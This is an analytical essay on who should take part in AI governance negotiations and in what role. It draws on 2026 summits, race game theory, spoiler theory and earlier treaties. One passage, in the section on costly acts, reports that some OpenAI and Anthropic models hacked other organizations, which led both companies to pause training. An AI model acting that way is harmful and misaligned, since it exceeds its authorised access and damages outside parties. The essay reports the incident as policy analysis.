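# Who should take part in AI governance negotiations, and in what role

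## The parties, the roles and the stages of a negotiation

In AI governance negotiations, governments try to agree on rules for building and using artificial intelligence, often with companies and scientists taking part. Some of these talks concern restraint, such as testing a model before its release or slowing development together. An agreement on restraint needs to include the states and companies that could undermine it, but many of them expect to do better without one. The convener has to decide whom to invite and what each participant may do.

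On 17 June 2026 the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, had lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France, with the heads of AI companies. Donald Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic sat beside the host, Emmanuel Macron, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). These three companies are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that 11 company heads attended and that the talks lasted more than two hours, during which China came up several times. China had no seat at the talks and was not among the eight guest states that the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto listed for the summit, which included India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

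The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* noted that the lunch produced no binding commitments. Any commitments would have left out China, which has the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power, and the companies they were meant to restrain would have helped to shape them. Should China and the companies have taken part, and in what role?

### Seven roles

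In rough order of formal power, a state or company can take one of these roles:

- A party with a veto is a state that accepts the obligations of an agreement and can stop a decision alone. In talks between two governments both have this power. Larger bodies give it to every member when they decide only by consensus.
- A party with a vote accepts the same obligations but can lose. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, works this way. Its member states have one vote each and look for consensus first, then settle for a two-thirds majority, as the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik, in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intelligent majority"), explains. If all 38 founding states took part in a vote, 13 of them could block a decision and 12 could not.
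- A signatory company signs a voluntary commitment or code, which is not a treaty. It controls its own signature and nobody else's.
- An observer may attend and speak but cannot vote or block. Bangladesh chose this status at WAICO.
- A consulted party gives information or comments when those who decide ask for them.
- An implementer carries out what others have decided. Panama's ports and customs authorities are to do this in the pilot of an American scheme for documenting and speeding up shipments of chips and critical minerals.
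- An outsider has no duties under the agreement and no say in it. China was one at Évian, and at WAICO so is every member of the G7 and the European Union, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* pointed out.

A participant's formal power is a poor guide to its leverage, meaning its ability to make an agreement work or fail. An outsider with its own chips and models can undo a deal that dozens of voting parties have signed. Implementers have no vote, but a rule about how to train models fails if the engineers who train them work around it.

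A state can also hold different roles in competing forums. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on chip and mineral supply chains, in June 2026 and then became a founder of WAICO. The WAICO agreement does not forbid belonging to both. However, Washington has drafted a warning that states that join the Chinese organization may lose their place in the American coalition. Sytnik stresses that the warning is still a draft.

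### Six stages

A negotiation has several stages: setting the agenda, finding facts, drafting, deciding, carrying out the decision, and checking that everyone has done so. The same state or company can have a different role in each.

France set the agenda at Évian and chose the guests and the theme, which was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence" (WTOP News, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). A lunch on that theme can cover how to deploy AI safely, but it is a poor setting for asking whether to deploy it more slowly, whoever attends. What an agenda leaves out also matters. In May the G7's digital ministers had updated the Hiroshima AI Process framework, under which companies report on how they manage the risks of their models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and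 colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) notes that the leaders' texts in June did not mention the framework.

The United Nations has set up a separate body to find facts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members from all UN regions and is co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. When the panel presented its first report in July 2026, the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they said this would politicize the evidence. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all 193 member states, is responsible for drawing conclusions. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) defends this arrangement and contrasts it with the closed meeting at Évian. No government can veto the panel's assessment of the evidence, and countries without a frontier developer can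 take part in its work. But the panel has a three-year mandate, while the dialogue is mandated for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so the panel may still be producing evidence after the dialogue has ended.

Consultation also informs this stage. The UN organizers consulted for six months before the first dialogue and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. The choice of whom to consult can therefore change what the problem appears to be well before anyone votes.

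Members with equal votes can still have unequal influence over drafting. Sytnik makes this objection to WAICO, whose council treats its members alike. The secretariat that will prepare the council's decisions sits in Shanghai, the agreement doesn't require posts to rotate among regions, and there is no standing scientific body independent of the members. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French developer Mistral, had a similar worry about the Americans at Évian. He told Politico that a company becomes unassailable in foreign markets by owning the standards and enforcing them. On that view, a government that wins a vote on whether to have standards loses most of the benefit if it lets the leading companies write them.

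Different parties should carry out an agreement and check compliance with it, because a developer that grades its own compliance has an interest in passing. Participants in a Brookings meeting held under a rule of anonymity generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes that now test models, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues.

Suppose a group of states wants developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. A developer could advise on which tests work and comment on a draft, take no part in the states' decision, then run the tests once the rule applies and open its records to an outside evaluator. It would have been consulted and later become an implementer, without ever being a party. A rival state could send scientists to the fact-finding and a delegation to observe the drafting, then decide whether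 to join after seeing the text. For most participants, it is therefore more useful to ask which stages they enter and with what powers than whether they are included.

The main weakness of this approach is that what happens in one stage affects the others. Whoever supplies the facts also shapes the draft. A company or state with no part in the decision can respond by withholding what it knows, so a convener who offers it a lesser role needs some way to make it cooperate.

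### Why states and companies need different handling

Only states and organizations they have set up, such as the European Union, can make treaties. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a treaty on AI and human rights, opens in the name of "the member States of the Council of Europe and the other signatories". No company can become a party to it. A company can sign a contract with a government or a public pledge, but it can usually drop the pledge if its management changes its mind. A company that signs also commits only itself, whereas once a state has ratified a treaty and passed laws to implement it, the duties cover every developer on its territory, including those not invited to the negotiations.

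States bind companies through domestic law, and a drastic example came days before the Évian lunch. On 12 June the United States government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar all non-Americans, inside or outside the country, from two of its frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). Anthropic complied by suspending both models for every customer. Washington needed neither a treaty nor the consent of the governments whose citizens lost access. None of those governments could have given Anthropic the same order with the same effect.

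A government with that power is not obliged to use it. Ten days earlier Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The European Union, by contrast, legally requires developers to evaluate and test their most capable models and to inform regulators. When a government promises to restrain "its" companies, negotiators should ask whether the promise rests on a voluntary scheme or a legal requirement.

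Companies bring knowledge of how they trained a model, what it did in internal tests and which safeguards failed. Outsiders see much less. Participants at the Brookings meeting complained that, beyond published safety frameworks and model cards (the summaries that developers release with a model), they could hardly tell how the laboratories manage risk. Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* quotes the division of labour that Altman proposed at Évian: "We develop the technology, and the citizens of the free world make the rules." That division is hard to maintain while the rule-makers depend on the developers to tell them what the technology can do.

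Companies also influence their own governments privately, outside any negotiation. Exame's *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, influenced how the US government applied the June restriction. The claim is second-hand, but it is consistent with the general point that a company excluded from a negotiation may still influence it through a government that takes part.

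### Who can gain from an unregulated race

A race here means competition in which each developer or state moves faster and with less care because it expects the others to. Several groups can gain if no agreement restrains the race.

Leading developers keep their customers and their head start. *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two of the three big laboratories at Évian were preparing to list their shares on the stock market. A delay is very expensive for a company about to list, and for its existing investors. Trailing developers have a different reason to dislike limits. A rule that holds everyone at today's level can keep them in second or third place, and a rule that requires costly tests is hardest on the company with the smallest budget.

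Chip makers sell to everyone competing to develop AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the American company Nvidia even sells some advanced processors to China under licence, although Washington restricts that trade.

Governments compete for military or economic advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide and act faster than their adversaries. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that Trump said after the Évian lunch that AI needed care, "but we're leading China". According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which helps explain his confidence. Some countries far behind both may benefit too, since rivalry gives developers a reason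 to offer models cheaply or release them openly. Speakers at the Brookings meeting thought that China had done more for poorer countries through open models than through its diplomatic promises.

### The forums open at the end of 2026

Two of the forums below changed in the autumn. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count. According to the American Treasury secretary, the two leaders later agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no written statement recording this. WAICO began to collect its members' formal approvals, and China was the first of the 38 founders to give one, as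 EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported in November.

The network of government AI safety institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The newest instrument in the table is the White House accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

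| Forum | Who decides | What part companies have | Does the output bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | The two governments, each with a veto | None announced | No |
| G7 | The member governments, by common agreement | Guests of the leaders in 2026 | No; political declarations |
| AI summit series (Bletchley Park 2023 to New Delhi 2026) | Each government, on whether to sign the declaration | They attend, and some sign voluntary commitments | No |
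| UN Global Dialogue | The 193 member states | They speak and send submissions | No |
| UN Scientific Panel | Its 40 experts, on the findings only | No seats for companies as such | No; no policy recommendations |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A council of member states, one vote each | They may donate, if the council approves | The founding agreement binds states that join, without compulsory arbitration |
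| Network of AI safety institutes | The government institutes | Some give institutes access to models under separate agreements | No |
| White House accord | The US administration and the companies that sign | Signatory companies | No; voluntary |

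## Working out who gains from a race and who can block a deal

Actors that gain from an unrestrained race may have different reasons to resist a deal. Some would restrain themselves if they could trust their rivals to do the same, while others would keep racing even then. A convener should try to tell them apart before offering anyone a role, because reassurance is enough for the first group, but changing the second group's behavior would take payments or threats.

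### Three questions for each actor

The first step is to list the parties, and research on civil wars offers a test for whom to include. oiip, an Austrian institute for international politics, quotes the principle of "sufficient inclusion" that Darby and Mac Ginty drew from the South African peace process. It covers everyone who represents a significant part of their community and "all actors who have the ability to destroy an agreement". SWP (2003), a German foreign-policy institute, suggests looking for troublemakers at the table, behind it and under it. In AI, the people behind the table include investors and the engineers who train the models. Engineers can have more leverage than their job titles suggest. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, notes that Google employees pressed the company in 2018 to back out of Project Maven, a US Department of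 Defense project.

The convener then asks of each name on the list:

1. What does it gain or lose if nobody is restrained?
2. What does it gain or lose if everybody is restrained, its rivals included?
3. What can it do to make a deal work or fail?

The answers to the first two questions describe an actor's interest, and the answer to the third describes its leverage. It is best to answer the questions separately for a government and for the companies on its territory. Reis argues that states often have an incentive to rely on powerful corporations rather than constrain them, so the two sets of answers may be similar. But a government also has to worry about accidents that a company would not pay for.

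These questions leave out the cases in which one side restrains itself and the other does not. A small example shows why they matter.

### A race between two players

Suppose two developers, or two states, each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers show how much one player values each outcome.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This player restrains | 3 | 0 |
| This player races | 4 | 1 |

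In this game, a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing gives it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both players race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Proof that the rival will keep its promise to hold back doesn't help, because a player with that proof can still get 4 by racing.

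Now suppose that racing alone risks an accident that would hurt both sides, and that this risk lowers the 4 to 2. Let *p* be the probability that the other player restrains. On average, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better when 3*p* > *p* + 1, which means *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, and each player's choice depends on what it expects of the other.

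Assurance can persuade a player in the trust dilemma to restrain. If inspections raise its estimate of *p* from 0.4 to 0.6, it will switch from racing to restraint even though its payoffs are the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's payoffs must change first. A penalty of 1.5 for racing alone would cut that payoff from 4 to 2.5. Even then, the player would restrain only if *p* were above two-thirds, so it would need assurance as well.

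*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the general condition for cooperation. A player's payoff is *a* for joint restraint, *b* for restraint alone, *c* for racing alone and *d* for a joint race. When *a* is larger than *c* and *d* is larger than *b*, restraint is the better choice if the player thinks the chance of the other's restraint is above a threshold. Rearranging the paper's condition gives that threshold as (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)). The paper lists five factors that favour cooperation: more trust, a better outcome from joint restraint, a smaller loss from restraining alone, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a worse outcome if everyone races. A convener can therefore change payoffs as well as build trust. If compensation raises the payoff of a player left restraining alone from 0 to 0.5, the threshold in the example falls from one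 half to one third. The two-choice table is too simple, according to the paper, since companies can cooperate by degrees and may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

Researchers disagree about which version describes AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the race could start a war, end in loss of control or damage the winner's own political system. A state that trusted its rival not to build superintelligence would then not want to build it either. The paper also gives an example of how this can fail. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the system, and a 20% chance that China will build it if Washington does not. If Washington considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. The paper argues that verification could lower the 20% figure, and that it need not be perfect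 because the level of trust required is always below certainty.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar view by changing the payoffs. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task.) They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3 and a joint race 2. They lower the value of a joint race to 1 because of catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres before its lead became decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. However, racing still never does worse than restraint under these payoffs, and a player would be indifferent only if it were certain that its rival would hold back. The argument needs one more step, which their claim that cooperation has benefits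 of its own could supply by raising the value of joint restraint above 3.

Some actors may prefer that all sides race rather than that all hold back, which game theorists call a deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with this feature in each round. Over the whole game, two players who always develop safely earn 59 points each, while two who never do can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The unsafe pair therefore does better on average if the risk of disaster is below about 13%. Below that level, better inspections would not bring such players to an agreement, because they would rather both race than both hold back.

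*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a richer model and also finds that the outcome depends on the level of risk. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing chance of a disaster that ends their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the type the paper studies. At medium risk, both racing and pacing (deliberate, coordinated slowing) can last, and at high risk only pacing can. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, though racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and the paper notes that a firm that also counted the harm to society would be easier to restrain. It adds that pacing is harder to sustain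 when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the same concern with four quantities: the value of keeping an agreement, which is set at 1, the value of winning a race, the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and the probability that whoever breaks the agreement first goes on to win. For example, if winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing and the chance of catastrophe is 20%, then slow detection that gives the first to cheat a 90% chance of winning makes cheating worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44, more than keeping the agreement. If quick detection cuts that chance to 50%, cheating is worth 0.8, less than keeping the agreement. Two governments can therefore agree about the danger and still behave differently because one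 of them expects its cheating to be detected too late.

### Limited, greedy and total spoilers

The tables assume that every actor weighs costs and benefits in the same way. Stedman (2000, first published as an article in 1997) does not make this assumption in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*. He studied leaders and parties who used violence to undermine peace agreements in civil wars, and sorted them by their goals and how committed they were to them.

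Limited spoilers want something specific, such as safety for their followers or a share of power, although they may make heavy sacrifices for it. Stedman's response is inducement, which means meeting the demand if the other parties can accept it. The United Nations did this at considerable cost in Mozambique, where the rebel movement RENAMO eventually accepted an election defeat and disarmed.

Greedy spoilers want more when they have little to lose and the risks are low, and less when they have a lot to lose and the risks are high. Concessions alone encourage them to ask for more. Stedman recommends long-term "socialization", in which the outsiders who oversee the peace set rules for acceptable demands, reward compliance and punish breaches. He classes the Angolan movement UNITA as a greedy spoiler. The overseers in Angola relied on inducement, and UNITA went back to war after losing the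 1992 election.

Total spoilers want exclusive power and will not change their aims. Concessions strengthen them, and they tend to defy empty threats. The remaining options are to defeat them by force or to use a "departing train" strategy, in which the process goes ahead without them and its overseers protect those who take part. Stedman credits the departing train strategy with weakening the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia.

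A response to one spoiler can also embolden another. In Rwanda the UN put pressure on President Habyarimana to carry out the agreement he had signed, threatening to withdraw its peacekeepers if he didn't. But the threat encouraged the Hutu extremists outside the agreement, who wanted the peacekeepers gone.

These categories correspond loosely to the games above. A limited opponent of an AI agreement might be a developer that would accept safety tests if its rivals took them too. A greedy one would sign and then look for exemptions, and a total one would refuse whatever its rivals did. But Stedman writes about violence, and says spoilers exist only once at least two sides have publicly committed to peace. By that definition, a company that lobbies against a proposed AI rule is an opponent but not yet a spoiler. The departing train strategy is also less useful for AI, because a developer left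 behind can go on training models unless the others control something it needs, such as chips.

Critics object to the typology itself. E-International Relations, an online journal, reports that many find Stedman's definition of a spoiler narrow and pejorative. The label can also be partisan, since whoever runs the process judges which demands are legitimate. In Rwanda, the United States and France wanted to include the extremist party, but its rebel rivals vetoed giving it a role in government. They may well have been right, but they had a stake in excluding it. A government with a lead in AI could likewise apply the label to any state that wants to catch up.

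Another objection is that the process may be at fault. A summary by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, describes work arguing that imposed or badly designed peace processes can encourage spoiling. If so, a convener who meets resistance should check the draft for problems before deciding that the opponent is a spoiler. E-International Relations' *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories* argues that the two explanations can be combined.

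The most serious practical difficulty is that motives are hard to see and can change during talks. Observers disagreed about whether Habyarimana was an extremist playing for time or a pragmatist afraid of his own followers, and his stalling fitted both accounts. The greedy type is even harder to diagnose because its aims change with how much it would lose by pursuing them, so the label can explain almost any behaviour after the event. According to GSDRC's summary of Stedman, overseers misjudge actors partly because of earlier commitments to them, a doctrine of assuming good faith, and the overseers' own organizational interests. A diagnosis is best treated as a guess, to be revised as the actor does more.

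### Comparing words with costly acts

Public statements are weak evidence of an actor's type. A developer in the trust dilemma will praise mutual restraint, but a developer in the prisoner's dilemma also has good reason to, because it wants its rivals to slow down. An act is more informative if it would set back a developer that meant to keep racing.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The number of signatories later passed 1,300. They asked Washington to support international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI that automates its own development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a pause. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow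 down alone. A player in either dilemma would describe its position the same way.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes endorsements of the letter from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. The post also relays estimates, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Elon Musk's xAI was absent. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

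A company risks little by endorsing this letter, because the letter asks somebody else to prepare tools for later use, but an employee may risk more by signing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves the list of signatories from the first day, when 267 of them were anonymous. The letter is therefore better evidence about the staff than about their employers. It suggests that a convener would find allies inside the companies, and perhaps people willing to report a breach.

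In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Joining one would be a harder test for a company than asking Washington for help, but a refusal would be harder to interpret, because the company might fear that antitrust law forbids such an arrangement. An OpenAI signatory of the July letter raised that problem.

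Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training of new models after disclosing in July that some of their models had hacked other organizations. By September they had largely restarted, with stronger safeguards. This shows that both companies will accept an expensive delay when their own systems alarm them. The pauses are weaker evidence of whether they would accept one because of a risk that all developers share, and neither had made a formal pause part of its policy on pacing.

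Companies have to choose which rules to fight, so their lobbying shows which ones matter most to them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI opposed certain rules, for example on the use of copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. A company that uses this argument against one rule may use it against others. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration reportedly considered action against Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Center for American Progress says that American technology companies pushed back strongly, and the US government has so far not acted against those models. Anthropic took a different position, which a convener would miss by treating the industry as one actor. According to the software developer Willison, the company said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models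 but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the copying of a model's abilities from its answers.

Election spending is a stronger signal of a developer's position than a lobbying letter, since the money is gone whether or not the candidate wins. It also shows that developers disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed candidates who favoured strict state rules on AI. Anthropic gave money to a rival group that supports safeguards. Brockman's donations were personal, however, so they are weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy than corporate donations would be. Spending against state laws is also compatible with wanting a single national or international rule. If a company spent money against those rules as well, that would be stronger evidence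 that it opposes regulation in general.

Chip makers' interests are easier to identify because export controls directly reduce their sales. Nvidia has publicly argued against tighter controls, which is consistent with its licensed sales to China. But this doesn't show how it would respond to a limit on training that applied to all its customers. Such a limit could cost it more, although no rival would gain the lost business.

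Governments need the same scrutiny. On 8 September the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this describes a trust dilemma, and evidence of Chinese restraint should change his answer. It may also be a convenient reason to refuse. The Center for American Progress considers both readings. It also describes what it calls a secret, de facto licensing system for American frontier models. The administration gives something up by running such a system, which suggests that it takes some of the risk seriously. On the Chinese side, Xi Jinping has called for AI that is "always under human control", and a post by the state broadcaster asked for a distinction between real security threats and mere technological competition. Beijing gave up little by making these statements, and would give up more by accepting outside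 tests of a Chinese model before its release.

### Interest and leverage of eight actors

The entries below are judgements for late 2026. "Interest" means interest in a race that nobody restrains.

| Actor | Interest in an unrestrained race | Leverage over a deal |
|---|---|---|
| United States | High but mixed. It leads, and Axios estimates that about 40% of its stock market is tied to AI. An accident would hurt it too. | Very high. It can order the leading developers to act and has most of the world's AI computing power. |
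| China | Mixed. It wants to catch up, but a rogue model could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the Center for American Progress thinks that Beijing fears an American one most. | High. It has its own frontier developers, and nobody can recall an open model once it is out. |
| Netherlands | Moderate. Its company ASML sells more chip-making machines when everyone is building. | High but narrow. Only ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Withholding them does nothing about chips already in use. |
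| Taiwan | Fairly high. The race brings orders to its chip manufacturer TSMC and gives Washington a reason to protect the island. | High on paper, since TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. It depends on American protection, so it is unlikely to defy Washington. |
| Leading developer | High but conditional. It keeps its customers and its lead, yet a disaster would end its profits. | High. It knows what its unreleased models can do and can hide it for a time. |
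| Trailing developer | High. A freeze would fix it in second or third place, and the race experiment found that falling behind drives unsafe development. | Moderate. It can undercut a slowdown by carrying on or by releasing its model openly. |
| Chip designer | High. It sells to all the competitors, and a joint slowdown would reduce all their orders at once. | Fairly high. It could build monitoring into its chips or design products that fall just outside a rule. Governments can still block its exports. |
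| Large market such as the EU | Low to moderate. It has few frontier developers to profit from a race but fears falling further behind. | Moderate. It can set conditions for selling AI to its consumers but cannot stop training elsewhere. |

Some of these entries will be wrong, and an actor's response to what it receives tends to reveal the mistake. Suppose a convener thinks a developer only needs assurance that its rivals will comply, but the developer is in a prisoner's dilemma and would gain from defecting even if they did. After inspectors confirm that its rivals are complying, the developer may still ask for exemptions or delay its own inspection. Stedman found that spoilers inside an agreement often work by stealth and comply just enough to seem willing. A developer could do this by reporting promptly on its released models while building more capable ones internally.

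If the convener mistakes a greedy actor for one with limited goals, each concession produces a new demand. A frightened actor that is threatened rather than reassured will probably speed up, because the threats confirm its fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a race can become self-fulfilling in this way. A frightened actor's demands usually stay the same throughout the talks and concern what its rivals are doing, and it complies better when it gets that information.

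The convener can also use the timing of delays to help tell whether resistance comes from a leader or from domestic groups behind the leader. If a government stalls after its own companies or armed forces protest, and not after anything its rival does, further assurances from the rival are unlikely to help. The convener then needs to deal with those groups or find out what the government would need to overrule them.

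## What happened when earlier treaty talks excluded, consulted or included those who stood to lose

In earlier treaty talks, governments have given reluctant companies and states every role from outsider to party with a veto. These cases are useful but easy to misread, because a treaty's success may have depended less on who took part than on a cheap substitute for the banned product, a small number of producers, or a ban that inspectors could easily check.

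### Tobacco: an industry shut out of policy

Members of the World Health Organization adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003. Tobacco companies could speak at public hearings before the talks opened, but only governments negotiated. Some of those governments, including China's and Japan's, owned tobacco companies in whole or in part, so the industry was not fully excluded. More than 180 states have since joined.

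Article 5.3 extends the exclusion to national policy by requiring parties to protect their public health policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests, as the medical publisher BMJ explains. It does not forbid contact with the industry. In the United Kingdom, tobacco companies may still answer public consultations on tobacco control, and ministries publish only limited details of their meetings with the companies, according to the University of Bath's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025).

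Campaign groups in each country score how well its government applies the article. They answer 20 questions under seven headings, such as conflicts of interest and the industry's part in developing policy, and a lower score means less interference, according to the Global Tobacco Index website. The latest edition, the *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) from the anti-tobacco watchdog STOP, covers 100 countries from April 2023 to March 2025. Scores got worse in 46 of them and better in 34. STOP's *Government Efforts to Protect Policy from Tobacco Industry Interference Deteriorate* reports that companies offered policymakers paid trips to their facilities and promised investment and jobs, and that some lawmakers proposed bills on the industry's behalf.

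The countries that best resist tobacco industry interference include Brunei, Botswana, Finland and Ethiopia. BMJ's *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025) infers from their different incomes and regions that political will matters most. If so, the protection lasts only as long as the political will does. New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd in two years, largely because it repealed its smoke-free generation laws and cut taxes in a way that benefited Philip Morris, and because more people moved between political and lobbying jobs, according to Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index*.

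New Zealand's case also shows a weakness in the index. If repealing a tobacco law worsens a country's score, the index is not independent evidence that keeping the industry out leads to stricter laws. The raters also want a particular result.

About one in three adults worldwide used tobacco in 2000, and about one in five does now. Some of that decline would probably have happened without the convention, since smoking had been falling for decades in many rich countries as governments raised taxes and restricted advertising. Excluding the tobacco industry also had unusually few drawbacks, because a health ministry can tax cigarettes without information that only cigarette makers have. Supporters of similar conflict-of-interest rules for AI companies have to account for the fact that regulators still depend on developers for information about their models.

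### The ozone layer: producers as technical advisers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave producers a larger role. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Companies lobbied around the talks, but states made the decisions. States first agreed to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998. Engineers from companies that made or used CFCs then joined government and academic experts on technical panels, which reported which uses could switch to substitutes and how soon. Governments used these reports to tighten the treaty, agreeing in 1990 to phase out CFCs fully by 2000 and in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries.

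Every member state of the United Nations now belongs to the Montreal Protocol. The parties have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040. Admirers of the protocol conclude that states should make the decisions, with producers as advisers.

DuPont's case suggests another explanation, because the company had a commercial reason to accept the treaty whatever its role in the process. The American company was the world's largest CFC maker, with roughly a quarter of output. It opposed limits for more than ten years and scaled back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it came out in favour of an international limit, which would also bind its foreign competitors, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making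 CFCs. Its substitutes cost more to produce than CFCs, so they would sell widely only if governments restricted CFCs. With its large research budget, DuPont could expect to do better in that market than its smaller rivals.

But substitutes only partly explain the phase-out. For many uses, no substitute was on sale in 1987, and the prospect of binding cuts gave companies a reason to develop one. Many electronics manufacturers didn't need DuPont's new chemicals, because they learned to clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. The panels helped spread such solutions, so they probably sped up the phase-out. A fund for developing countries and limits on trade with states outside the treaty also helped.

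Some of the substitutes the producers preferred, hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties had to agree to reduce those too. Technical advisers may favour the option they can sell, even if they know more than anyone else about the alternatives.

### Chemical and biological weapons: two industries and two results

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993. Its inspectors needed access to ordinary chemical plants, since a factory that makes pesticides or plastics can also handle ingredients for weapons. Negotiators therefore consulted chemical industry trade associations about which substances to list and how to protect trade secrets. From the late 1980s, governments ran practice inspections at working plants with the owners' cooperation. The final rules allow "managed access", in which a company can cover sensitive equipment if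 it shows in another way that nothing illegal is there. When the United States Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry lobbied for the treaty.

The convention has 193 parties. Its inspectors verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, the last of which the United States destroyed in July 2023. The system has failed in other respects. Syria joined in 2013 but later used chemical weapons again. No state has ever asked for a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a site in another member state.

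The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors or other means of verification. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain facilities and accept visits to them. The American drug industry's trade association opposed routine visits because inspectors might learn how a company grew or modified a valuable organism. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed when the United States rejected the text in July 2001.

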